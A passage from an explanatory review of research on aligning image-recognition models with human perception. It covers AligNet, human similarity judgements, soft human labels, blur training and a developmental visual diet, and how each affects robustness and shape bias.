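AligNet raised average accuracy by 5.6 points on ImageNet-A's difficult photographs, but by only 1.8 on ImageNet-C's distortions and 1.4 on ImageNet-R's artistic renditions. SigLIP models became slightly worse on the last two. The researchers accept that AligNet does not help much when distortion or artistic style causes the mistake. Learning that lizards resemble other animals may help a model recognise an unfamiliar lizard, but it doesn't help the model recognise a lizard in a noisy image.

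The paper lists an ImageNet-C score of 72.3 for ViT-B with AligNet, beside 34.3 for an ordinary ViT-B from another study. Most of this 38-point gap probably comes from differences between the two studies, since the average gain from AligNet in the researchers' own before-and-after comparison was only 1.8 points.

### How much the human judgements added

The comparison with the unaligned teacher tests whether a strong teacher and extra training could produce the same gains without human judgements. For learning from one example, they mostly could. The difference between students of the two teachers was much smaller than the difference between AligNet students and the original models, and the researchers attribute the gain largely to the teacher model and their training method. Human judgements added a small, fairly consistent and statistically significant improvement.

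Students trained on random triplets did substantially worse at one-example learning than those trained on triplets drawn from clusters. Triplets drawn using ImageNet's own labels worked about as well as those drawn from clusters.

Human judgements had a much larger effect on similarity structure. The unaligned teacher lowered DINOv2's score on coarse triplets by 8 points, while the aligned one raised it by 11. Forty-nine people also rated the similarity of 200 image pairs, each from a single ImageNet category, on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the aligned teacher's student and at −0.12 with those from the other student, which seemed to separate images by superficial features such as colour and style.

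The evidence about distribution shift is less direct. The teacher model, SigLIP-So400m, improved on BREEDS when trained on AligNet, and some students overtook it on one of the four datasets. The researchers see this as a sign that the human judgements added something the teacher had lacked. But the students could also have benefited from their own earlier training, and every model received extra training, so the results don't isolate the effect of the human judgements.

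Two of the models show that neither human-like similarity nor robustness guarantees the other. A ViT-B trained from random starting weights on AligNet alone agreed with people on THINGS almost as well as the other students did. But its one-example accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size, and it was also far behind on the altered versions of ImageNet. The original SigLIP-So400m did better on BREEDS than any other original model, but it agreed with people less than DINOv2 did, with an odd-one-out accuracy of 44.2% compared with 51.2%.

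Making a model more human-like can worsen its performance on other tasks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) notes this effect for simple transformations fitted to human similarity judgements. A method called gLocal avoids it by changing the broad arrangement of the representations while preserving which images are close neighbours.

### Other sources of similarity

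Human judgements can also enter training through the labels. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10H, which records how often people chose each of the ten classes for each CIFAR-10 test image. If 40 of 50 people call a picture a cat and 10 call it a dog, the training target is 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". These targets contain some similarity structure, because people confuse cats with dogs far more often than with trucks.

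That paper concludes that such training improves robustness. But less certain targets might help even if they contain no information about people. Label smoothing, which uses no human answers, also slightly lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error in Yang and colleagues' results. A stricter control would keep the amount of uncertainty in each human label but shuffle how it is divided among the wrong classes.

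Fine-tuning on judgements about altered copies of an image seems to help with different tasks. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, Sundaram and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on the NIGHTS triplets were better than the originals at counting objects, finding images of a particular object and dividing images into regions. Not every task improved. The tasks that improved depend on details that a category label leaves out, so these gains are not evidence of robustness to distortion.

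A model can also become more human-like without any human similarity judgements. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares AlexNet-style networks trained on a few broad classes with one trained on 1,000 classes. A network trained on 64 classes derived from a vision transformer matched people's THINGS judgements better than the 1,000-class network did. The advantage remained when the researchers reduced both networks' representations to the same small number of dimensions. Because the broad classes came from another model, some of the improvement may again come from what that model had learned.

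Another approach trains networks to match recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. *Monkey upload* reports that earlier studies mostly matched a network's early layers to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and found that the networks were more robust to adversarial attacks and common distortions. V1 responds to simple features such as edges and bars, so matching it is a different goal from matching people's judgments of similarity, such as whether a lizard is more like a frog or a leaf.

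### Training on blurred images

Researchers have also tested whether training for robustness makes a model more human-like. Much of what people see is blurred, especially away from the centre of their gaze, whereas most training photographs are sharp. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight convolutional network designs on sharp images only, on mostly sharp images with some blur, or on an equal mixture of sharp images and four strengths of blur.

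Networks trained on the equal mixture had a much higher shape bias than ordinary networks, although still lower than people's. Training with blur also made networks more robust to most of the 19 distortions tested, including kinds of noise absent from the training images. In the 2018 laboratory study, by contrast, robustness to one type of noise transferred poorly to others. One likely reason for the better transfer here is that strong blur made the networks rely on coarser patterns, which survive many kinds of distortion.

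Jang and Tong compared similarity structure by using brain scans of people looking at objects to find which images produced similar patterns of brain activity, and then finding which produced similar representations in each network. When the analysis combined sharp, blurred and finely detailed images, training with blur improved the match between the networks and both early and later visual areas. In monkeys, it improved predictions of individual neurons' responses in the two earliest visual areas but not in two later ones.

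The blur-trained networks matched the brain better partly because they were worse at telling objects apart by fine detail alone. When images contained only fine detail, the brain's early visual areas responded similarly to different objects, while ordinary networks told the objects apart easily. Jang and Tong's scans do not measure people's judgements about which objects are alike, so they don't show whether the networks agree with those judgements.

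*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that networks trained on a mix of blurred and sharp images performed most like humans across levels of blur, but blur training improved their recognition of global shape only slightly or not at all. Starting with blurred images and moving to sharp ones, mimicking how a baby's sight develops, also brought little benefit.

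### A developmental visual diet

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated more of this development. They altered the training images using combined measurements of human sight from birth to age 25. Early images are blurred, nearly colourless and missing their weakest patterns of light and dark. The images gradually become normal as the network's simulated age increases. In one version, it increases by two months with each pass through the data.

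On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A mild version of the diet raised these to 70% and 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the strongest reached 90%, within the human range. Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the changes:

| What develops with simulated age | Shape bias |
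|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% |
| Sharpness | 41% |
| Sharpness and colour | 44% |
| Sensitivity to contrast | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Sharpness alone had little effect, which may explain why the earlier study found little benefit from moving from blurred to sharp images. Jang and Tong's larger gain may have depended on keeping strong blur in the mixture throughout training.

A network's shape bias can rise without the network getting better at using shape, so Lu and colleagues also tested whether networks could recognise shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 8.7% of the shapes, one trained on stylised images 14.3%, and one trained on the strongest diet 36.2%. The diet therefore changed more than the networks' preference for shape over texture.

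The diet also improved robustness. In tests of 16 kinds of distortion at high severity, the network trained on the diet was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on faults such as compression and missing pixels. Under one strong adversarial attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network. The gain on blurred images is unsurprising because the diet included blur, but it included no noise, snow or rain.

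Shape bias was lower when Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network received the same range of alterations in random order. The order of the images therefore has its own effect. This is good evidence that the diet caused the higher shape bias, but not that using shape caused the robustness. Relying on strong, coarse patterns could produce both the shape bias and the robustness. The tests also don't show whether the networks group different objects as people do, so a network with a human level of shape bias might still group lizards with plants.

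### Robust models with unusual mistakes

Some existing models are highly robust without behaving like people. Noisy Student classified distorted images more accurately than people did, but the images it got wrong were quite different from the ones people got wrong. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a model that makes far fewer mistakes than people cannot share most of theirs.

Similarity tests don't have that limitation, since a model can label every image correctly and still judge similarity as people do. But methods that help a classifier can reduce agreement with people on these tests too. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found lower agreement on judgements of visible damage with stronger regularisation, meaning constraints that discourage overfitting. Developers often use such constraints to help a model classify new images correctly.
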